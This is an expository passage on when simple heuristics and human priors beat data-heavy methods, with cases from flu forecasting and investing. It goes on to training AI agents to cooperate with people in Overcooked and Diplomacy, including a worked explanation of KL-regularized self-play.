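| Rides timed | Average alone (w = 0) | Mixture (w = 2/3) | Guess alone (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 1 |

After two rides, using the neighbor's guess cuts the error by two-thirds, even though the guess is wrong. After eight rides, using it makes no difference. After a hundred, it makes the error about eleven times as large, because the bias from the guess stays the same while the variance of the average has almost disappeared.

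Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how cues overlap, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of that overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this explanation with a version of the rule that ranks each cue by how much it adds to the cues before it. This version used more information from the data, but its accuracy on new cities fell to about the level of the neural network and the decision trees.

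### Equal shares and a single data point

Investing is a good test of this explanation because the textbook method requires so many estimates. To find the best balance of risk and return among 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which describe how each pair of assets moves together. Putting an equal share into each asset requires none of these estimates.

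In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of market data. No model was consistently better on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading required. Using figures typical of American shares, they calculated that the standard optimizing method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors commonly use ten years of data. The calculation also assumes that the market behaves the same way throughout, which is unrealistic over centuries.

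Google Flu Trends had plenty of data but was less accurate than a simple rule. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. The model did very well in its first test but missed the swine flu outbreak in 2009. The engineers then expanded it to about 160 variables, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks between 2011 and 2013. Google closed the project in 2015.

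*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's flu estimates with a rule that repeats the latest weekly figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The rule came from psychological research showing that people rely on recent events when circumstances change quickly. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38. The rule was also more accurate when the researchers used the official figures available at the time, before later revisions, with an average error of 0.27 points against Google's 0.42.

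Google trained its flu model under different conditions from those it had to predict. The training data came from years when flu spread in winter, but swine flu spread in summer. News reports also led healthy people to search for flu symptoms, which made searches a less reliable sign of illness. More search data of the same kind would not have corrected either problem.

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent Modelling of Influenza Incidence"*, argues that the rule predicted better because it adapts, not because it is simple. Predicting the long-run average every week would be just as simple but usually useless. When flu suddenly jumps to a new level, the latest-figure rule is wrong once and then catches up. Castle argues that designers can make complex models adapt too. The rule fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases doubled every week, its forecast would always be half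 the true number. Katsikopoulos and colleagues' results partly support Castle, since a regression using the same latest figure did about as well as the rule, and slightly better on the unrevised data.

Some useful rules come from people who do the job. Managers at an airline and a clothing company told researchers that they considered a customer lost after nine months without a purchase. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while a statistical model fitted to the purchase records misclassified 27% and 25%. For an online music retailer, the two methods did equally well.

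### Knowing which rule to use

These examples are less helpful to someone who has to choose a rule before knowing the results. If every heuristic works in some environments and fails in others, a forecaster needs to know which kind they are in.

Mathematics partly explains why simple rules can beat complex models. When the best weight for each cue is larger than all the later weights combined, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, lower-ranked cues can never outweigh a higher one, so no weighted sum of the cues can beat take-the-best. Gigerenzer and colleagues found weights of this kind in 4 of the 20 datasets. They also show that tallying becomes more accurate as the number of cues grows, because many weak cues can correct the mistakes of a strong one.

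But a forecaster with a small sample can't easily tell what the best weights are, and even knowing them may not be enough. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with weights of this kind and no correlation between the cues, where take-the-best has no bias. It still predicted worse than the version that allows for overlap, because its ranking of the cues varied more from sample to sample. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) proves that using all the evidence is best when uncertainty about its precision is below a threshold, and that stopping early is best above it. The proof covers only a narrow class of problems, and anyone applying it must still estimate that uncertainty.

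People can learn which rule to use from feedback. In an experiment that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants acted as bank advisers and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. For one group, take-the-best gave the right answer about 90% of the time, and for the other group a weighted sum did. Over time, the first group made more choices that matched take-the-best, and the second group made fewer. But this learning also takes data, and a forecaster with very few cases may have none to spare for choosing a rule.

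### Heuristics as extreme priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argue that ignoring information is never the best policy. Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over the possible answers (the prior) and updates it with data. They prove that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian inference in the limit of an infinitely strong prior.

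The model for tallying assumes that we know which way each cue points, for instance that a higher league position makes a soccer team more likely to win. Its prior for each cue's weight is the positive half of a bell curve with width η. When η is large, the data largely determines the weights, as in ordinary regression. As η approaches zero, the prior pushes every weight toward zero, and the average value of each weight divided by η approaches √(2/π), or about 0.8, regardless of the match results. The weights become tiny but equal, and because only the larger total matters in a comparison, adding them up gives the same answer as counting cues.

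For take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues use a prior that removes the effects of overlap between cues but keeps each cue's validity, and then follow the strongest cue. In both cases, weakening the prior gradually turns the heuristic into regression. They tested the full range of strengths on the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest, and a prior of intermediate strength did best on every one.

The commuter's table shows the same thing. After two rides, the guess alone (an error of 1) beats the average alone (2), but the mixture beats both. The best weight on the guess falls as the commuter times more rides, from 2/3 after two rides to about 0.04 after a hundred, when the mixture is still very slightly better than the average alone. A heuristic keeps the weight at 1 however much data arrives. In the house-price data, take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 cases and lost when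 they learned from 100.

Parpart and colleagues also found that regression did better than tallying when they gave both methods the direction of each cue in advance. With little data, regression sometimes gets a direction wrong, for example by estimating that a bad league position helps a team. Part of the advantage of simple rules may therefore come from a small piece of human knowledge that a designer could also give to a complex model.

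A practical difficulty is that Parpart and colleagues could see which strength was best by checking the test results, while a forecaster has to choose beforehand. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, offer a way to make a bad choice less costly. Ordinary regularized regression penalizes weights for being far from zero. They penalized weights for being far from those of tallying or take-the-best instead, using the formula

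error on the training data + penalty strength × (distance from the heuristic's weights)².

The researchers varied the penalty strength, using 50 training pairs from each of the 20 datasets. When the penalty was very strong, the ordinary method shrank every weight to zero and predicted no better than chance, while the new method's accuracy fell only to that of the heuristic. Pulling the weights toward a scrambled version of the regression result gave no such protection, so the heuristic's content mattered. With a moderate penalty and plenty of data, the model can move away from the heuristic. The penalty strength plays the same role as the regularization strength λ in training that keeps a self-playing agent close to human play.

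### The cost of thinking and the problems people meet

Parpart and colleagues leave out the effort of computing, which matters to a person in a hurry. Resource rationality includes it, and judges a way of deciding by the value of its results minus the value of the time and effort spent. For example, a shopper who could save ten cents by comparing forty kinds of rice for five minutes is probably right to take a familiar one. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the stronger claim that heuristics can be more accurate even when thinking takes no time or effort. Both explanations can be true of the same rule, but they have different implications for machines. Saving effort matters less for a fast computer, but a rule that reduces variance helps it as much as it helps a person. A system that infers people's goals from their choices also has to consider the effort of thinking, because the shopper's choice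 doesn't prove that they prefer that rice.

Neither explanation accounts for where a learner would get suitable rules without a psychologist to write them down. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues for meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small problems until it can learn a new one from a few examples. Researchers can also limit the network's computing resources to make it more like a person. The expectations the network learns depend on the problems it trains on.

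In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to make the training problems resemble everyday life. They asked a language model for thousands of pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and body weight, with plausible values for each. About 75% of the relationships were straight lines, and most of those sloped upward. The researchers trained networks on these problems and called the method ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI). Like people, the resulting network learned rising lines faster than falling ones and was more accurate between the examples it had seen than beyond them.

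They then trained three networks to choose between two options, each on about 7,000 problems. The network whose problems listed the cues in order of importance came to rely mostly on one cue, much like take-the-best. The network whose cues all pointed in a known direction weighted them almost equally, as tallying does. The third network had neither kind of information and used a weighted combination of the cues. Earlier experiments had found that people change strategy in the same way. Nobody had programmed the heuristics into the networks, so this supports the idea that such rules can come from adapting to an environment. Realistic problems weren't necessary for this result, though, because networks trained on problems from a hand-made formula developed the same three strategies.

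In 15 experiments on learning and choice, ERMI generally predicted people's answers better than established psychological models. Jagadish and colleagues compared the generated problems with real datasets and found similar patterns, but the numbers still came from a language model trained on human writing. If people write more about rising lines than falling ones, the network will learn the same bias. It might then match people partly because it learned from what they say about the world, and only partly because it adapted to the world itself.

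### Priors that replace data and priors that describe partners

The neighbor's guess about the bus stopped being useful once the commuter had timed enough rides. Human games similarly lost their value in Go because every game AlphaGo Zero played against itself followed the same rules as its later games.

Now suppose the commuter times buses in another town, where they run 3 minutes late on average instead of 6. After n rides, the commuter's expected squared error is (6 − 3)² + 4/n. It is 11 after two rides and 9.04 after a hundred, and it never falls below 9. The neighbor's guess has a squared error of 1, so it remains better no matter how many buses the commuter times there.

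An agent that learns to cooperate through self-play is in the same position, because it learns more about its copies with more games, but nothing about people. Chater and colleagues note that economists treat other people as part of each person's environment. If so, information about human partners is information about the agent's environment, and self-play can't replace it.

An agent that watched people for long enough could replace its initial guess about how they behave with what it observed. But those observations are human data too, so the agent would still depend on people. The observations can also go out of date, as Google's records of flu searches did. A prior that describes how an agent's partners behave stays useful however much the agent plays with copies of itself, as long as the partners keep their habits.

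## Overcooked: self-trained agents with human teammates

An agent that trains only with copies of itself may learn nothing about people, so Carroll and colleagues tested whether practicing with a model of people would make it a better teammate for them. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Practicing with the human model helped. Two years later, agents trained without any human data did even better, and later experiments suggest that much of the self-trained agents' trouble working with people had little to do with human habits.

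### The kitchens and the agents

Two cooks share a small grid. At each step, a cook can move one square, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, so their interests never conflict.

There are five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily block each other. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks collide unless they go around in the same direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks work in separate areas, each suited to different jobs. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, either cook can do the whole job by walking around a long central counter, but passing onions across it is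 faster.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained one behavioral clone on half of the recordings to serve as a practice partner, and a second on the other half to serve as a human proxy in tests.

J(π, ρ) is the average team score when the agent follows policy π and its partner follows policy ρ. Self-play seeks a policy with a high J(π, π), while a best response to a clone c maximizes J(π, c). To find a best response, Carroll and colleagues started the agent in self-play and gradually replaced its copy with the clone. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the beginning never learned to cook well, because the clone earned the points for them.

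### Results with people

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far lower with the human proxy. They struggled even to match the clone. The best-response agent did much better with the proxy than the self-play agents did.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The best-response agent scored higher overall than both the self-play agent and agents from a group of three that had trained together. It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. The best-response agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of human play.

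These results exclude 41 games, mostly because people seemed to be testing the agent rather than cooking, for example by standing in its way. With those uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The trial therefore supports training with a human model, but less strongly than the simulations do.

### Why the self-play agents failed

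The self-play agents had fixed habits that worked only with copies of themselves. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used the top pot and ignored the bottom one. A person would start filling the bottom pot while the agent stood waiting for them to serve a soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the agents relied on everyone circling in a particular direction during each part of the job, and kept walking into people until the people gave way.

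A planning program failed for a similar reason. It calculated a nearly perfect plan for both cooks and updated it after every step, but every plan relied on the partner moving as efficiently as possible, and the human proxy was much slower. The program did well when the researchers gave it the proxy's exact policy. When they gave it the other clone's policy, it often got stuck repeating the same actions until the game ended. A human model can therefore do harm if an agent takes it too literally.

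People made up for some of the agents' rigidity. Within a single game, they learned which route an agent kept taking and stayed out of its way. The differences between agents were smaller with real people than with the proxy, possibly because the proxy couldn't adapt like this.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether a clone helped only because it acts more randomly than a trained agent and so led its partner into more varied situations, rather than because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because the group of three agents should also have met more variety and still did badly. But agents that train together can all settle into the same habits, so that group may not have been very varied.

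### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argued that an agent needs varied partners more than human ones. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, each from different random starting values, so that they can develop different habits. Save three versions of each: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and one from the end.
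2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with them, choosing a partner at random for each game.

The new agent maximizes its average score across the pool, (1/96) × Σ J(π, ρᵢ). Since the partners are frozen, the agent has to adjust to them. Suppose half of them go clockwise around Coordination Ring and half go counterclockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise will collide with half its partners, while one that watches which way its partner is going can work with them all.

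Adding partly trained partners to the training pool raised the agent's score with a human proxy from 4.7 to 10.6 soups per game. With an untrained partner that acted at random, the score rose from 1.0 to 8.6. An agent that has trained only with experts may never have had to finish a job that its partner abandoned.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games in kitchens like those of Carroll and colleagues. They delivered more soups overall with a Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a group trained together, or an agent trained as a best response to a behavioral clone. They also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although the preference over the best-response agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the others, which suggests that it spent less time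 blocked. It also divided its work almost equally between two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without training on their behavior, but weaker evidence against using human data in general. The rival agent's clone had learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, so the comparison was between training with 96 artificial partners and training with one rough model of a person. Human data also helped shape the winning method, because Strouse and colleagues used the human proxy to choose which agents to test with people.

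The pool is also limited to habits that self-play can find. In the game with conventions A and B, for example, more runs would never produce a partner that prefers B. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) addresses this by training new partners to work well with copies of themselves but badly with earlier partners. In a trial in Coordination Ring, only the agent trained with such partners scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. Knowing the other conventions was useful because the self-play convention best matched people's behavior in only about half of the situations where conventions differed.

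### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) went back to ordinary self-play but gave the agent a new kitchen in every game. Its generator rearranges the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters, and can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens that two cooks can solve.

Changing the kitchen during training can help an agent work with strangers. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can memorize a sequence of steps, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking something up. The sequence fails if a person is standing there. When the kitchen keeps changing, the agent has to look for the onions and for its partner, which also helps when the partner does something unexpected.

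Jha and colleagues tested the agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, two kitchens they had left out of the varied training. The agent trained on varied kitchens still scored higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained in the test kitchen, and lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains the agent to predict them. But people rated agents trained on varied kitchens as better partners, and the agent trained only on varied kitchens had the fewest collisions. Its habit of getting out of people's way may have lowered the team's score.

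When the researchers combined both kinds of variety by training agents with E3T's unpredictable partners in changing kitchens, the average score for pairs of separately trained agents in the five original kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. They suspect that such training needs larger networks and more time.

### Generating difficult partners

Another approach is to look for partners that the agent handles badly. A program that earns points whenever the team fails would soon learn to sabotage the cooking, so Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, restricted what it could do. They first trained a generative model on games between cooperative agents. Given a list of 16 numbers, the model produces a partner, and different numbers produce different styles of play. They then froze the model and trained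 a second network to choose numbers that maximize the agent's regret:

regret = J(ρ, ρ) − J(π, ρ).

Regret is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. For example, a partner that scores 200 with its copy and 60 with the agent has a regret of 140, so it is worth practicing with. A partner that stands in a corner scores 0 with its copy, so its regret can't be above zero. As the agent learns to work with one partner, that partner's regret falls and the network searches for another.

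In a study with 40 people, this agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method in a kitchen where teams could cook either onion or tomato soup. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, its score did not differ significantly from those of the two strongest earlier methods, perhaps because all three were already close to the highest possible score. In both kitchens, it beat an agent trained as a best response to a behavioral clone.

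*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) varies kitchens and partners together. Its method saves earlier versions of the agent as partners and returns to the combinations of partner and kitchen with the lowest team scores. In kitchens it had never seen, the agent outscored those trained by three other methods, both with human proxies and with people. Choosing combinations with low scores worked better than choosing those with high regret. Chaudhary and colleagues, who defined regret differently, had found the reverse because their network kept picking partners that did nothing. Saved versions of a trained agent can usually cook, so a low score with one of them is more likely to reveal a real coordination problem.

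All of these methods need trials with people, because human proxies don't reproduce everything people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how pairs divided the work of filling pots and delivering soups in recorded human games and in games played by clones trained on human data. The clones' games covered only part of the range found in the human games, so an agent could do well with a clone and still be unprepared for many people.

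### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that self-play agents fail with new partners in Overcooked mostly because they end up in situations they never met in training. The paper illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light one of two bulbs, an odd-numbered one if the animal is a cat and an even-numbered one if it is a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal.

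Alice and Bob don't need a convention, because the bulb always gives the answer. Still, pairs trained by self-play guessed perfectly together but failed with new partners. Suppose one Alice always presses the button for bulbs 3 and 4. Her Bob learns what those two bulbs mean, but doesn't know what to do when another Alice lights bulb 7. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random learned the meaning of every bulb and scored perfectly with everyone.

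To test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play. At intervals they paired the agents with one another, saved every tenth state of those games, and used the saved states as starting points for further self-play. An agent might start a game with a dish lying somewhere it would never have put one, but its partner was still a copy of itself. Different agents never trained together, so they had no chance to learn shared conventions.

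The table shows average scores in cross-play, and the gap between these and the agents' scores with their own copies.

| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary self-play | Cross-play, added states | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
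| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

Unfamiliar states explain nearly all of the gap in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit, where cross-play scores more than doubled but a gap of 44 points remained. In Coordination Ring, the gap was still 71 points, partly because the agents also became better at playing with their own copies. That gap may also reflect a real clash of conventions, since moving clockwise works as well there as moving counterclockwise.

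Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination with strangers. Their experiment supports this for separately trained agents, but it didn't include people, and agents can share habits that people don't have. In Cramped Room, ordinary self-play agents worked together almost perfectly, yet Carroll and colleagues had found that people did better there with an agent trained on a human model than with a self-play agent.

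Unfamiliar states could still explain much of the agents' trouble with human teammates. Gessler and colleagues tried the 2019 agents and found that leaving plates on several counters in Cramped Room could bring an agent to a standstill. Even agents trained on a human model stopped, although they had already learned everything they needed to make more soup.

The researchers also built new kitchens in which more practice with unfamiliar states isn't enough. In one, only one cook can see which soup to make, and delivering the wrong soup loses points. This cook can press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the counter. They scored 154 with their own copies and −55 with other agents. Practice with more states raised their score with other agents only to −17. Agents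 trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 46 with other agents but just 64 with their own copies, so none of the methods came close to solving the problem.

### High scores without much teamwork

A team can also score well when its members hardly cooperate. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one player's action enabled a useful action by the other. For example, if a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent adds it to a soup that the team later serves, that counts as one constructive interdependence, but passing the onion back and forth doesn't count.

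The study recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with four types of agent, including Fictitious Co-Play. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can work alone, team scores correlated strongly with the number of useful handovers (0.81). The correlation was only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. Teams with the highest-scoring agent in that layout averaged 76 points but fewer than two useful handovers per game.

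In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to act on 70% to 98% of the handovers that people started, and Fictitious Co-Play failed most often. Some of these may not have been real offers, since a person may put an onion down just to free their hands. But the researchers also paired the agents with a program that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner. The Fictitious Co-Play agent never used one, and the team scored zero. When it played with a copy of itself, it made no handovers. If the self-play agents in its training pool never learned to pass onions either, it had no chance to learn that an onion on the counter could be a handover.

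Two people in a large kitchen may reasonably work separately. But a score doesn't show whether an agent chose to work alone or couldn't cooperate. In early experiments, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive interdependence to the ordinary reward during training. The agents made more useful handovers and delivered about as much soup as before.

### What a small kitchen can show about human priors

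The Overcooked experiments show that an agent can cooperate with strangers without copying people or training with a model of them, but the agent's training still included some human priors. Fictitious Co-Play's designers defined success for the agent and gave it a small extra reward for putting an ingredient in a pot. They also included half-trained partners because they assumed that people differ in skill, which is a simple model of human behavior. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach a task. An agent rewarded only for delivering soup, for example, would hurry a person who wanted to take their time.

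Overcooked also has few conventions, and most of them are easy to see. If each self-play run is equally likely to settle on either direction around Coordination Ring, the chance that all 32 runs settle on the same one is about one in two billion, so the agent will almost certainly practice both. It can also see which way a new partner is going after a few steps. In the landmark-naming game, 32 runs would cover less than half a percent of the 6,840 possible languages, and watching a stranger walk around would not reveal which one they spoke.

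None of these studies fully separates the benefit of human-like partners from that of varied situations. A clearer test would be to train two agents in equally varied situations, give only one of them partners modeled on people, and compare how well they work with real people. Carroll et al. and Strouse et al. each suggested including several different human models in an agent's training, which would be a step toward this test. It would show how much human data adds once an agent already has varied partners.

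## Diplomacy: holding self-play close to human play with a KL penalty

Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War, has far more conventions than Overcooked, and a player can lose an army by misreading one. In a tournament with people, an agent trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play ranked first, while an agent trained only by self-play ranked 32nd.

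### The game and an agent trained from nothing

In Diplomacy, seven players each start with three or four units (armies and fleets) on a map of 75 locations. Thirty-four of the locations are supply centers, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighboring location, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. One unit can't push out another without support, so players need allies even though only one player can win.

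If a game ends in a draw, a player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of all players' squared center counts. A player with 10 centers, facing three players with 8 each, gets 100/292, or about 34%. Seven equally good players average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbor's army.

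Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so DORA works from a short list. One neural network proposes likely orders for each player, and another estimates the score each player can expect from the position that follows. The program finds an approximate equilibrium among the listed orders, then tries changing the orders of a few neighboring units at a time and adds any improved set of orders to the list. In one position, only two of Austria's more than four million possible turns would have driven out a French army, and random guessing would almost never have found them. As in AlphaGo Zero, training moves the networks toward the results of the search.

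DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where the minimax guarantee applies. It played 26 games against five top players, including the one ranked first, and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Like the Go program KataGo, it still had weaknesses. A program trained to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games.

The researchers compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that plans ahead using networks trained on human games. In the seven-player game, they put one agent among six copies of the other.

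| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA scored below an equal share among human-like players, and SearchBot did even worse among copies of DORA. The last two rows suggest a reason. The two versions of DORA differed only in their random starting values, but each did badly among copies of the other.

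Support orders show how this can happen. If France and Germany want to take a province together, one has to attack while the other supports that attack. If both attack, neither gets in, and if both support, neither moves. Which one attacks is a matter of convention. The players' scores always add up to the same total, but with seven players this no longer makes a strategy safe, because two who coordinate well can gain at the expense of a third.

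### Why starting from human play isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to start self-play from a behavioral clone of human players instead of from random values. Bakhtin and colleagues tried this, and the agents became much stronger against human-like opponents than DORA, but they got worse as training continued. The best version scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. In that version's training games, the candidate orders always came from the original clone. Without this restriction, the agent scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000, though a drop that small could be chance.

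An agent that starts from human play has humanlike partners only in its first games. After that, its partners are copies that have changed as much as it has. Suppose people usually let France attack and Germany support. If the copies by chance reverse these roles slightly more often in some position, an agent that expects the reversal earns slightly more reward in the next games. Once every copy has switched, the reward is the same as under the human custom, so the agents have no incentive to switch back.

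Starting from human play would be enough in the earlier game with conventions A and B, because copies that choose A only 5% of the time are far below the tipping point and settle on B. Diplomacy has a vast number of such choices, and some human habits are probably close to a tipping point. Other habits are mistakes, and as training removes them, the agent stops practicing against them. Cornelisse and colleagues found the same drift in driving, where self-play agents without a penalty moved further from human behavior throughout training.

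### A penalty for leaving human play

The remedy is to make the agent pay for straying from human play throughout training. The agent then maximizes

U(π) = u(π) − λ × KL(π‖τ).

Here u(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and τ is the anchor policy, usually a behavioral clone. The regularization strength λ sets how much distance from the anchor costs. The KL divergence measures that distance:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)),

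where the sum runs over all actions a and the logarithm is the natural one. If people choose A 5% of the time and B 95%, a policy of always choosing B has a divergence of log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Always choosing A has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3. The penalty is therefore small for doing consistently what people usually do, and large for doing consistently what they rarely do.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from action b to action a. This changes the reward in proportion to u(a) − u(b), and it also changes the penalty. At the best policy no such move can help, so for every pair of actions

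u(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) = u(b) − λ log(π(b)/τ(b)).

Both sides must equal the same constant, which we can call k. Rearranging gives log(π(a)/τ(a)) = (u(a) − k)/λ, and taking exponentials gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ).

The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's reward. The formula uses the sign ∝, meaning "in proportion to", because the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

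When λ is very large, u(a)/λ is close to zero for every action, so all the factors are close to 1 and the agent copies the anchor. As λ approaches zero, the factor for the best action outgrows all the others, and the agent maximizes reward. An action that the anchor never takes has a probability of zero at every value of λ.

λ determines how much extra reward an action needs to make up for being less common in human play. Suppose people choose one action 50 times as often as another. The agent will choose both equally often only if the rare action's expected reward is higher by λ × log 50, or about 3.9λ. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.1 the rare action must add 0.39 to the expected score, more than a third of a win. At λ = 0.0001, it must add only 0.0004.

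### The two conventions with a penalty

In the game with conventions A and B, two players get 1 each if both choose A, 0.9 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose two copies of an agent train together with an anchor that chooses A 5% of the time. Let p be the probability that each copy chooses A. Choosing A then earns p on average, and choosing B earns 0.9(1 − p). The formula becomes

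p/(1 − p) = (0.05/0.95) × exp((1.9p − 0.9)/λ).

An equilibrium is a value of p that satisfies this equation, so each copy's policy is the best reply to the other's when the penalty is included.

At λ = 0.5, if the partner still plays like the anchor, the right side is 0.0526 × exp(−1.61), or about 0.0105, so the best reply is to choose A about 1.0% of the time. If the partner also chooses A 1.0% of the time, the best reply falls to about 0.9% and stays there, which is the only equilibrium. Even if both copies begin by always choosing A, their successive best replies are to choose it 28%, 2.5% and 0.9% of the time.

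At λ = 0.1, there are two stable equilibria. In one, the copies almost never choose A, and in the other they choose it 99.9% of the time. Copies that start out choosing A less than about 66% of the time end up with the human convention, and copies that start above that end up with the other one.

The size of the penalty explains the difference. Suppose the partner always chooses A. If an agent switches from always A to always B, it loses 1 point of reward and its divergence falls from about 3 to 0.05. At λ = 0.5 the switch lowers the penalty by 1.47, which outweighs the lost point, so the agent switches. At λ = 0.1 the switch lowers the penalty by only 0.29, so the agent stays with A.

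| Regularization strength | How often the agent chooses A | Average reward with people |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (copies the anchor) | 5% | 0.815 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.848 |
| 0.1, human convention | almost never | 0.855 |
| 0.1, other convention | 99.9% | 0.051 |

A weak penalty lets the agent improve on people's play, since it no longer copies their occasional choice of A. But below a λ of about 0.16, the convention the agents settle on depends on their starting point as well as the anchor. At λ = 0.1, copies that start by choosing A at random half the time still reach the human convention. Below about 0.017, they reach the other convention, as they would without a penalty.

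### From chess to piKL

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) first tested the idea in chess and Go, where they didn't need a new algorithm because AlphaGo Zero's search already favors moves to which its network assigns high probability. If that network is trained to imitate human players, the search approximately maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, although the two policies appear in the KL term in the opposite order. Increasing the search's exploration constant, c, keeps its moves closer to the human ones.

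For chess, the researchers added a search of 50 simulations per move to Maia, an engine that predicts people's moves. Search raised Maia's accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%, using the version trained on those players. For players rated around 1100, accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With well-chosen settings, the versions with search also won more than 85% of their games against the same models without it.

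Maia's creators had found that search made its predictions worse, but they had used the settings of an ordinary engine, which give human moves less weight. When Jacob and colleagues reduced c far enough, their predictions got worse too. The improvement at moderate settings makes sense because people look ahead when they play, and strong players look further. A clone that picks moves without looking ahead misses this, so a little planning makes it both a better model of people and a stronger player.

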